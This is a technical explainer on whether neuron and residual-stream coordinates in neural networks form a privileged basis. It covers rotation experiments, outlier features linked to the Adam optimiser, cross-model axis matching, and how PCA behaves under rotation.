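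The entry for the residual stream applies specifically to transformers. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) notes that even ResNets, the most similar widely used architecture, have a nonlinearity either on the residual stream or wherever a layer accesses it. Reading single channels from a ResNet's stream is therefore more reasonable than reading single coordinates from a transformer's.

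### The partial cases: LayerNorm and rotary position encoding

Many transformers apply LayerNorm to the residual stream before each block reads it:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{r})_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{r_i - \mu}{s} + \beta_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $\mathbf{r}$, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are a learned scale and offset for each coordinate. Both the mean and the scales depend on the axes. For example, $(1, -1)$ has a mean of zero, so subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives $(1.41,\ 0)$, and subtracting the mean of that vector and then rotating back gives $(0, -1)$.

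In practice, layer normalization does little to align features with single coordinates. Subtracting the mean removes only the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and leaves every direction orthogonal to it unchanged. The scales $\gamma_i$ differ between coordinates, but we can multiply them into the next matrix without changing what the model computes.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on transformers of about 200 million parameters. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses one scale for all coordinates, and the model performed equally well. They then rotated the trained model by multiplying all its matrices by a random $R$ or its transpose. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed by much less than it varies between models trained from different random starting weights. So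 the function the model computes doesn't depend on the axes of the residual stream, although training can still make the axes differ, for example by giving a few coordinates unusually large values.

Llama 3 uses rotary position encoding, which affects only the queries and keys. The dot products of these vectors determine how much one token attends to another. The encoding divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair $m$ by an angle $t\theta_m$, where $t$ is the token's position and $\theta_m$ is a fixed angle for that pair. The dot product then depends on the distance between the two tokens instead of their absolute positions.

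Without rotary position encoding, we could apply any rotation to both the queries and keys of a head without changing their dot products. With the encoding, a rotation that mixes pairs of coordinates with different rotation speeds would change the attention scores. We can still rotate within a pair, because two rotations in the same plane give the same result in either order. It may therefore make sense to ask what a pair of coordinates does, but not what either coordinate does alone.

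### Do neurons beat random directions?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether neurons are any easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. They compared the images that maximise a single unit with the images that maximise a random direction. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector for image $x$, $e_i$ is the axis of unit $i$ and $v$ is a random vector, the two sets are the images with the highest values of

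$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle \quad \text{and} \quad \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

They did this for a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. In the digits network, the top images for one unit all had a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction all had a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron axes were no better than random ones for inspecting a layer, and that the information was in the space as a whole.

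Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, though, and did not count how often each kind of direction made sense. This is weak evidence, because Bolukbasi and colleagues later found that the inputs that activate a direction most strongly were misleading in BERT. Szegedy and colleagues also note that their analysis does not explain what a unit does on other inputs.

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual comparison with a measurement. They collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then measured how well those regions matched each concept:

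$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ that strongly activates unit $k$, $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, and the sums run over images. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, because two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area, but changing it did not change how the networks ranked. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of the labels for units they considered interpretable.

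Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The rotated activations contain the same information, and the classifier is no worse, because the rest of the network can begin by undoing the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, concludes that interpretable units emerge because training finds a special basis.

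The measure misses concepts outside its list and counts each concept only once, even if several rotated units match it. But an 80% fall is hard to explain if random directions match concepts as well as neurons do.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether a handful of top images had anything in common. The overlap score covers many more activations and falls when a unit responds outside the concept or misses parts of it. A random direction can easily do well on the first test and badly on the second. It gives some weight to every neuron, so its top images may just be ones that strongly activate a few interpretable neurons. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on pictures that show what parts of a network respond to, found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons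 do, which is consistent with both studies.

### Can later layers undo a rotation?

Rotating activations after the nonlinearity, as in Network Dissection, changes only how we read them. Rotating a layer's values before the nonlinearity also changes what the network computes. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) did this to a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer's values, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then repeated this for each later layer in turn.

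The later layers could not compensate for the rotations, and accuracy fell significantly, more so as the rotations reached deeper into the network. The drop was about as large as when the frozen layers had random weights instead of trained ones. Rotating and freezing just one layer also increased the error. We would expect this from the ReLU example, since a rotation before the nonlinearity changes which information gets through.

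This doesn't mean that there is only one good set of neurons for a task. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and looked for the best one-to-one matching between their neurons:

$$\max_{p} \sum_i \text{Cov}\big(X^{1}_i,\ X^{2}_{p(i)}\big)$$

$X^1_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in one network, and $p$ pairs it with a neuron in the other. A score near 1 would mean the networks had the same neurons in a different order. The scores were far below 1 and stayed nearly constant as the networks became up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

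The architecture fixes the axes, but it does not determine what each one represents. This is consistent with the small share of universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2. The early layers seem to matter a good deal. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same first two blocks and froze them, the neurons in later layers matched significantly better, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer.

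### Moving the preferred directions

None of these experiments isolates the activation function as the cause of the alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) does, by applying tanh along chosen directions other than the neuron axes. Tanh is an S-shaped function that squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. If features align with neurons because of the activation function, the activations should follow the new directions.

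To check this, Bird takes two of the preferred directions and turns a pointer through a full circle in the plane that contains them. At each angle $\theta$, he computes the share of activation vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the pointer:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\big|\{\mathbf{d} \in D : \hat{\mathbf{d}} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{b}}(\theta) \geq \epsilon\}\big|}{|D|}$$

$D$ is the set of activation vectors, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is one of them scaled to length 1, and $\hat{\mathbf{b}}(\theta)$ is the pointer. In the main example, $\epsilon$ is 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. He repeats the measurement for each pair of preferred directions. If the activations cluster around those directions, the share rises each time the pointer passes one and falls in between.

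Bird used autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. He left out the activation function just before the layer he measured, so that it could not align the activations directly, and avoided normalisation and other components that might favour particular axes. In the main example, with 24 neurons and 48 preferred directions, the share of data near the pointer rose and fell in step with the preferred directions after training, but not before. The activations did not align with the ordinary neuron axes. Up to about 90% of the data was near the pointer in some planes, and almost none was in many others.

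This is good evidence that the activation function can cause the alignment, at least in small autoencoders. It is weaker evidence about features because, as Bird points out, a whole dataset may cluster around the axes without each axis representing one concept. He did find some neurons that matched single concepts, though.

A related paper, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), compares networks that have preferred directions with networks that have none. Bird paired the usual elementwise tanh with a version that depends only on the vector's length:

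$$f_{\text{elementwise}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \tanh(x_i)\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}_i \qquad\qquad f_{\text{isotropic}}(\mathbf{x}) = \tanh(\|\mathbf{x}\|)\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

The vectors $\hat{\mathbf{e}}_i$ are the neuron axes. The two functions agree on the axes, where both send $(1, 0)$ to $(0.76,\ 0)$. They differ away from the axes, where the elementwise function sends $(1, 1)$ to $(0.76,\ 0.76)$ and the isotropic one sends it to $(0.63,\ 0.63)$. The isotropic function gives the same result however the axes are rotated, so it has no privileged basis.

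The activations tended to form separate clusters with the elementwise function and stayed more continuous with the isotropic one. Bird suggests that interpretable neurons may be a by-product of the activation functions people use, and reports preliminary signs that the clustering makes reconstruction worse. These networks are much simpler than a language model, where the optimiser, normalisation and fixed vocabulary could each also favour particular axes.

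### Aligned neurons can still have several meanings

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but it does not ensure that each neuron has only one feature. Bricken and colleagues' 512-neuron layer had a privileged basis, yet the person rating its neurons could not make sense of a typical one.

Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen by training small networks to pass ten features through five ReLU neurons. When most features were usually present, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features, and some networks had both kinds of neuron. Even features that shared neurons typically corresponded to particular sets of neurons instead of being spread over all of them.

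The task was a little artificial, since copying features doesn't require a ReLU and the networks tended to work around the ReLU they had. Computing absolute values does require one, and when networks with six neurons were trained to do this for three features, each feature had two neurons of its own, one for positive values and one for negative. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the networks again moved from one feature per neuron to several as the features became rarer.

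Many neurons at intermediate levels of sparsity had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for one or more others. The main feature accounted for nearly all of the strongest activations. The other features appeared mostly among the weaker activations, so they would be missing from a list of top examples.

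## Do the coordinates of the residual stream mean anything?

A transformer computes the same function whichever axes we use for its residual stream, so the architecture gives us little reason to expect one coordinate to stand out. But in 2022, Dettmers and colleagues reported that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

Elhage and colleagues tried to explain these outliers in their 2023 paper on the residual stream. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would point in a random direction and contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 20 would change a typical coordinate by about 0.56. A single coordinate with a value of 20 therefore suggests that something in the model or its training privileges the axes.

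In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

### The kurtosis test

The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't need one. They chose kurtosis, which they computed over the coordinates of one token's vector $\mathbf{r}$ and then averaged over many tokens:

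$$\text{kurtosis}(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries. (Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis differently, for the values of one neuron over many tokens.)

Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis should be about 3. Each feature then has a random direction, which we can generate by drawing every entry from a Gaussian distribution and rescaling the vector. The activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Multiplying a Gaussian by a constant or adding independent Gaussians gives another Gaussian, so the entries of the activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3.

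Outliers have a large effect on kurtosis because it uses the fourth power of each coordinate's deviation from the mean. If 1,279 coordinates follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3. After a random rotation of the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts. A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but activations in a privileged basis can also have a kurtosis of 3, for example if the feature strengths follow a Gaussian. And because a few extreme values can determine the result, we can infer little from a high kurtosis about the 1,200 or so coordinates that are not outliers.

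### Layer normalisation and rounding errors

The outliers don't seem to come from LayerNorm, even though it depends slightly on the axes. They remained when Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all axes alike. If anything, the tails became slightly heavier.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a very small number to a very large one loses some of the small number's digits. A model could avoid this by keeping large and small features in different coordinates. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, so it does not depend on such an arrangement. But rounding errors could still have affected its training.

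To check this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, they applied the same rotation whenever a block read from the residual stream, and its inverse whenever a block wrote to it. In the second, every read and every write had its own rotation. The rotations do not restrict which functions a model can learn, and both models learned as well as an ordinary one.

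The residual stream of both models had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, outliers appeared after the rotation, where the vectors entering the MLP blocks had tails about as heavy as those in an ordinary model. Rounding errors in the residual stream can't easily explain these outliers, because the sums that form the stream were computed in axes that had none.

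When each read and write had its own rotation, the tails were small and appeared mostly in the early layers. It seems that one layer can produce a slight preference for its own axes, but large outliers need many layers using the same axes.

### Why suspicion fell on Adam

The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimiser that Elhage and colleagues used. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients (the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight) into changes to the weights. For each weight $\theta_i$, Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and a running average $v_i$ of its square. Apart from a correction for the first steps, it updates the weight by

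$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each weight's step therefore depends on the size of its own past gradients, which makes the update depend on the axes.

Suppose a model has two weights and its first gradient is $(2, 1)$. On the first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it moves the weights along $(1, 1)$. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(0.71,\ 2.12)$. Adam moves along $(1, 1)$ in those axes too, which is the direction $(1.41,\ 0)$ in the original axes. With either set of axes, plain gradient descent moves the weights along $(2, 1)$ in the original axes.

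The model with one shared rotation fits this explanation, because its outliers appeared in the axes in which Adam updated the blocks' weights. But Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally. They reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations, without training a model with a different optimiser, and they could not exclude a mechanism nobody had thought of.

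### Changing the optimiser

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with different optimisers and measured the average kurtosis of the residual stream. It was 140 with Adam and about 70 with RMSProp, which, like Adam, divides each gradient by a running average of its size. It was 3.2 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't do this, and 5.0 when they added momentum, a running average of past gradients, to SGD.

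SGD learns slowly, so they trained the SGD models for eight times as long. The SGD model with momentum ended with a lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the Adam model (25.3 compared with 26.6). So its low kurtosis was not just a sign that it had learned less.

They then built an optimiser, OrthoAdam, to keep Adam's speed without its dependence on the axes. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. In the same set-up, OrthoAdam reached a kurtosis of 3.0 with a perplexity of 26.8.

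All of these models had two other changes. One was a normalisation with a single scale for all coordinates. The other was to the softmax function, which turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1. Even a head that finds nothing relevant has to put its attention somewhere, and it often puts it on the first token, the only one that every later token can attend to. Kaul and colleagues replaced softmax with a function they call softmax-1:

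$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{1 + \sum_j \exp(x_j)}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator allows all the weights to be close to zero. This matters here because the first token also has the most extreme outliers. The table gives the kurtosis for the first token and for the others. All the models in it used the single-scale normalisation and trained for longer than those above.

| Model | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
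|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | No | No | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2, 130M | Yes | No | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2, 130M | No | Yes | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2, 130M | Yes | Yes | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2, 130M | No | No | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2, 130M | Yes | No | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2, 130M | No | Yes | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2, 130M | Yes | Yes | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | No | No | 1,656.5 | 351.9 |
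| GPT-2, 1.4B | Yes | Yes | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that adaptive optimisers such as Adam are the main cause of the outliers, and that the attention on the first token is a separate problem. The GPT-2 results mostly support this, since OrthoAdam alone removed most of the kurtosis at tokens after the first. But OrthoAdam made no difference to the Llama 2 model until they also changed softmax, so the two problems may be less separate than they suggest.

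Normalisation also affects outliers. In the shorter runs, models trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 still had a kurtosis of 188 with ordinary LayerNorm and 381 with Llama's normalisation, which learns a scale for each coordinate. Kaul and colleagues showed that such a scale can produce outliers even when the optimiser has no preferred axes. This is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding that outliers can appear without LayerNorm. Adam is clearly one cause, but probably not the only one in current models.

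These experiments also suggest that outliers are not very informative. The same coordinates are outliers whatever the input, so we learn little about any particular input by seeing that they are large, although smaller changes in their values could still carry information. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outliers do not correspond to any meaningful feature, and their models without outliers predicted text just as well as the ordinary ones.

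Outliers can dominate a PCA, and they make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model in 4 bits each, its perplexity rose from 13.4 to about 3,578. The perplexity of the model without outliers rose from 13.3 to 13.6.

### Do the other coordinates carry information?

To find out whether ordinary coordinates mean anything, we need to compare them with rotated axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia families. The other three were Mamba models, which don't use attention.

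Their method starts with two tables of responses to the same sentences. $X$ has a column for each coordinate of a model's residual stream. $Y$ has a column for each thing they want to match, such as a coordinate of another model. For each column $j$ of $Y$, they use one part of the data to find the column of $X$ with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, and call it $i(j)$. They then measure how well these pairs correlate on sentences that they did not use for matching:

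$$s(X, Y) = \frac{1}{d_Y}\sum_{j=1}^{d_Y} \sigma_j\,\rho\big(X^{\text{test}}_{i(j)},\ Y^{\text{test}}_j\big)$$

$\rho$ is the correlation, $d_Y$ is the number of columns in $Y$, and $\sigma_j$ is 1 or −1, so that a match with a negative correlation also counts. Correlations ignore scale, so a coordinate can't score well just by having large values. The researchers also left out each sentence's first token, because its activations were so large that they inflated the results.

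They computed this score for three sets of axes:

- the native axes, which are the model's own coordinates;
- random rotations of them, averaged over ten rotations;
- an optimal rotation, which they found by adjusting the axes to make the score as high as possible.

In essentially every comparison, the native axes did better than random rotations but worse than the optimal rotation. Arbitrary axes would do no better than random rotations, while axes that gave every column of $Y$ its own coordinate in $X$ would do as well as the optimal rotation. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical".

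#### Other models

The researchers first used 627 sentences to compare a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with the 11 others and with a second copy of itself trained from different random starting weights. The average score was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 for random rotations, a gap of 0.021 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The gap was positive in all 12 pairs. The second copy of Pythia had the highest native score, 0.30, but its gap was about the same as the others. So the effect doesn't depend on the two models having the same architecture.

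#### Brain activity

For the second comparison, $Y$ contained brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Each column was one voxel, a small cube of tissue, from brain areas that process language. In one experiment, the scores were 0.065 for the native axes and 0.054 for random rotations. In the other, the scores were 0.071 and 0.052. The native axes scored higher for all 12 models in both experiments.

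The scores are low partly because the scans are noisy. The researchers selected the most reliable voxels for this analysis, but even among these, the average correlation between a voxel's responses in two sessions was only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. When they used all the language voxels, the native axes were about a third of the way from the random score to the optimal one.

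#### Linguistic features

The third comparison comes closest to testing whether we can read a coordinate, because $Y$ contained properties that people can name. For three sets of examples, the property was correctness: whether an invented word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a phrase put something in the right category ("caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "caterpillars, and other gems"). The other two sets contained people's ratings of 13,372 words. One covered how strongly people experience what a word refers to through senses such as sight and smell, and the other emotional qualities such as pleasantness.

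| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models where native did better | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammar (average of 12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The optimal scores show that these features are easy to find if we can choose the direction. A rotation can point one axis anywhere, so the optimal score for a single feature is roughly the score of the best direction in the whole space. A single rotation fitted to all the features at once did almost as well. This is not very surprising, because the features make up only 23 columns, and even GPT-2 small has 768 axes to match with them.

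### Why a consistent gap doesn't make coordinates readable

Nearly every model shows a gap, which is strong evidence that the native axes are not arbitrary, but the gap is small. A correlation of 0.27 means that one coordinate accounts for about 7% of the variance in another, and a correlation of 0.25 means about 6%. Someone reading a list of top examples would be unlikely to notice this difference. The annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT found patterns in random directions about as often as in coordinates, as we would expect if the advantage of the native axes is this small.

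A privileged coordinate may also respond to several unrelated things. De Varda and colleagues measured whether a coordinate carries more information about a target than a rotated axis does, which they note is different from whether the coordinate has a single meaning. The large gap between the native and optimal scores suggests that most of the information about these features lies along directions that combine many coordinates.

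The native axes are also more useful than rotated ones for finding a short list of coordinates that help predict a given feature. De Varda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each feature from all the coordinates, then measured the kurtosis of the probes' weights, which is high when a few coordinates have most of the weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native axes than in random rotations. However, this doesn't show that the model itself uses the same few coordinates.

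### Where the preference comes from

The preference for the native axes seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of same-size Pythia models at 29 points during training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The average gap between native and random scores was 0.003 before training, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 by the end. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens, and the gap was still growing at the last checkpoint.

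This preference is much stronger in some other systems. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether the responses of individual neurons in the brain matter, or only the geometry of the whole population. De Varda and colleagues took their matching score from this project and describe its results, which were published in full in 2026. In vision and hearing networks, and in the sensory parts of the human brain, the native axes also matched across systems better than random rotations did, and they were much closer to the optimal rotation than the axes of language models are.

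De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may be the reason, because a language model has to use the same vector for grammar, word meaning, reasoning and much else. The architecture is at least as plausible a reason, since convolutional networks usually have a privileged basis by design and the residual stream does not. Measuring the same score on the MLP neurons of these language models would help distinguish the two explanations.

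Researchers also have different ideas about why native axes would match across systems. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) mentions the possibility that the brain's preferred axes for categories such as faces, places and food reflect the biological importance of those categories. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation that also covers artificial networks. It builds on the idea that a harder task has fewer good solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to be similar.

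They distinguish between two kinds of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset) turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one matches a single neuron in the other, apart from its scale. Rotating one layer's activations therefore preserves weak alignment but usually breaks strong alignment.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment implies strong alignment under certain conditions. Suppose two ReLU networks are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinearity. Each ReLU neuron puts a bend in the next layer's response at the point where its input crosses zero. An affine map can't remove a bend, so the bends in one network have to match bends in the other, and this forces the neurons to line up. The argument only works for neurons that the task uses, meaning that their inputs do cross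 zero and that the next layer reads them. If any network that solves the task needs at least $m$ such neurons, then in a layer with $d$ neurons,

$$\text{share of neurons aligned} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

So if a task needs at least 300 of the 512 neurons in a layer, at least 59% of the layer's neurons must have a match in the other network.

Real networks are less closely aligned than this. Only about 1% to 4% of neurons in GPT-2 small and medium passed Gurnee and colleagues' test for universality, and Brown and colleagues' image networks matched poorly neuron by neuron. The theorem assumes exact weak alignment. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, but it includes constants that nobody has calculated for real networks. The theory is currently better at explaining why neurons would align at all than at predicting how many do.

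For transformers, their proof covers the MLP neurons but not the residual stream coordinates, which have no bends to match. Two models could therefore have perfectly matched MLP neurons but unrelated residual stream axes. The theory does not predict the small preference that de Varda and colleagues measured.

De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may provide the link. Adam scales the update of each MLP output weight separately, and these weights determine how much each neuron adds to each coordinate of the residual stream. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to the same kinds of things they do, and if those neurons have counterparts in other models, the coordinate might too. They have not tested this, but one could check whether the coordinates that match best across models get most of their input from a few well-matched neurons.

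## What does PCA show about activations?

PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. It needs no labels, so the researcher then has to work out what these directions mean. De Varda and colleagues, by contrast, had labels, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, which let them search for the best direction for a linguistic feature. Barez and colleagues credit PCA to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933.

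### The algorithm

PCA starts with the $n \times d$ activation matrix $X$.

1. Centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column. The result, $X_c$, is the same cloud of points, moved so that its average is at the origin.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, $C = \frac{1}{n} X_c^\top X_c$. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the units. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is positive if units $i$ and $j$ tend to rise and fall together.
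3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$. These are directions $\mathbf{v}_k$ of length 1 with $C\mathbf{v}_k = \lambda_k \mathbf{v}_k$, where the number $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, they are the principal components.
4. Project the inputs onto the components. The product $X_c\mathbf{v}_k$ gives every input a score on component $k$.
5. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues. This gives the share of the variance that each component explains.

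PCA uses eigenvectors because the variance of the inputs along any direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 is $\mathbf{v}^\top C\,\mathbf{v}$, which is largest when $\mathbf{v}$ is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector is the first component, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all earlier components.

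In practice, most software skips the covariance matrix, which for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B would have about 268 million entries. It computes the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix instead:

$$X_c = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components, the columns of $U\Sigma$ are the scores, and each eigenvalue is $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2/n$, where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. At most $\min(d, n-1)$ components have nonzero variance, so 200 inputs give at most 199 such components however wide the layer is.

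### Two neurons and four inputs

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four inputs give the activations $(2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both columns already have a mean of zero. The squares in each column add up to 10, and the products of the two columns add up to $4 + 4 - 1 - 1 = 6$. Dividing by 4 gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $C$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, 4)$, and by $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, -1)$, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Scaled to length 1, the components are $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ and $(0.71,\ -0.71)$, which correspond to the sum and difference of the two neurons.

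| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | −2.83 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The first component explains $4/(4+1) = 80\%$ of the variance. We could not have worked this out from each neuron's variance alone, since both are 2.5. But if we keep only the first component, the last two inputs become identical, although they are opposites in the full space.

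Researchers sometimes condense all the eigenvalues into one number, the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and $d$ if all $d$ components have equal shares. Here it is $25/17 \approx 1.5$. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses this ratio to compare versions of the language model Qwen3 playing different personas. In one fine-tuned version, the personas varied along fewer effective directions, especially near the last layer.

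### What a rotation does to the components

If we rotate the activations, replacing $X_c$ with $X_cR$, the covariance matrix becomes $R^\top C R$. Its eigenvectors are $R^\top\mathbf{v}_k$, with the same eigenvalues as before:

$$(R^\top C R)(R^\top \mathbf{v}_k) = R^\top C\,\mathbf{v}_k = \lambda_k\, R^\top\mathbf{v}_k$$

The scores don't change either, because $(X_cR)(R^\top\mathbf{v}_k) = X_c\mathbf{v}_k$. The components have simply rotated along with the data.

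Rotating the four points above by 45 degrees moves them to $(0,\ 2.83)$, $(0,\ -2.83)$, $(1.41,\ 0)$ and $(-1.41,\ 0)$. The first component now lies along the second axis, but it still explains 80% of the variance, and every score in the table stays the same.

PCA therefore works as well on the residual stream as on MLP activations, but it can't use a privileged basis. The first component is a mixture of two neurons in the original axes and a single neuron after the rotation. If single neurons had clear meanings in one of these layers but not the other, the PCA scores would not show the difference.

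This holds only if we don't rescale the columns. Some people divide each column by its standard deviation before running PCA, so that units with large values don't dominate. After this step, the first component still explains 80% of the variance in the original four points, but each component explains 50% in the rotated points, so there is no longer a distinct first component.

### True and false statements

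PCA became a popular way to look at language models partly because of plots in *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark (2023). To test whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of a statement as a direction, they built sets of simple statements. In one set, every statement had the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". Statements in other sets gave the English meaning of a Spanish word or compared two numbers, and some sets contained negations of the statements in another set.

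To decide which activations to use, they first gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt that ended by asking whether it was true that Chicago is in Canada. Then they replaced one residual stream vector at a time with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Vectors at the end of the statement, including its full stop, had a large effect in some of the early and middle layers. For the plots, they used the vector at the full stop in layer 15 and left out the question.

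In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements within a set formed visibly separate groups on the first two components. This is more convincing than a linear classifier separating its own training data, because PCA doesn't use the labels and so can't overfit to them. One set had only 354 statements, each represented by a vector with thousands of coordinates, so a linear classifier could probably separate them under any labelling.

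Truth had a good chance of being among the top components because Marks and Tegmark designed each set of statements to vary in little else. When they used the vector at a statement's last word instead of at the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, for instance putting all those ending in "China" together.

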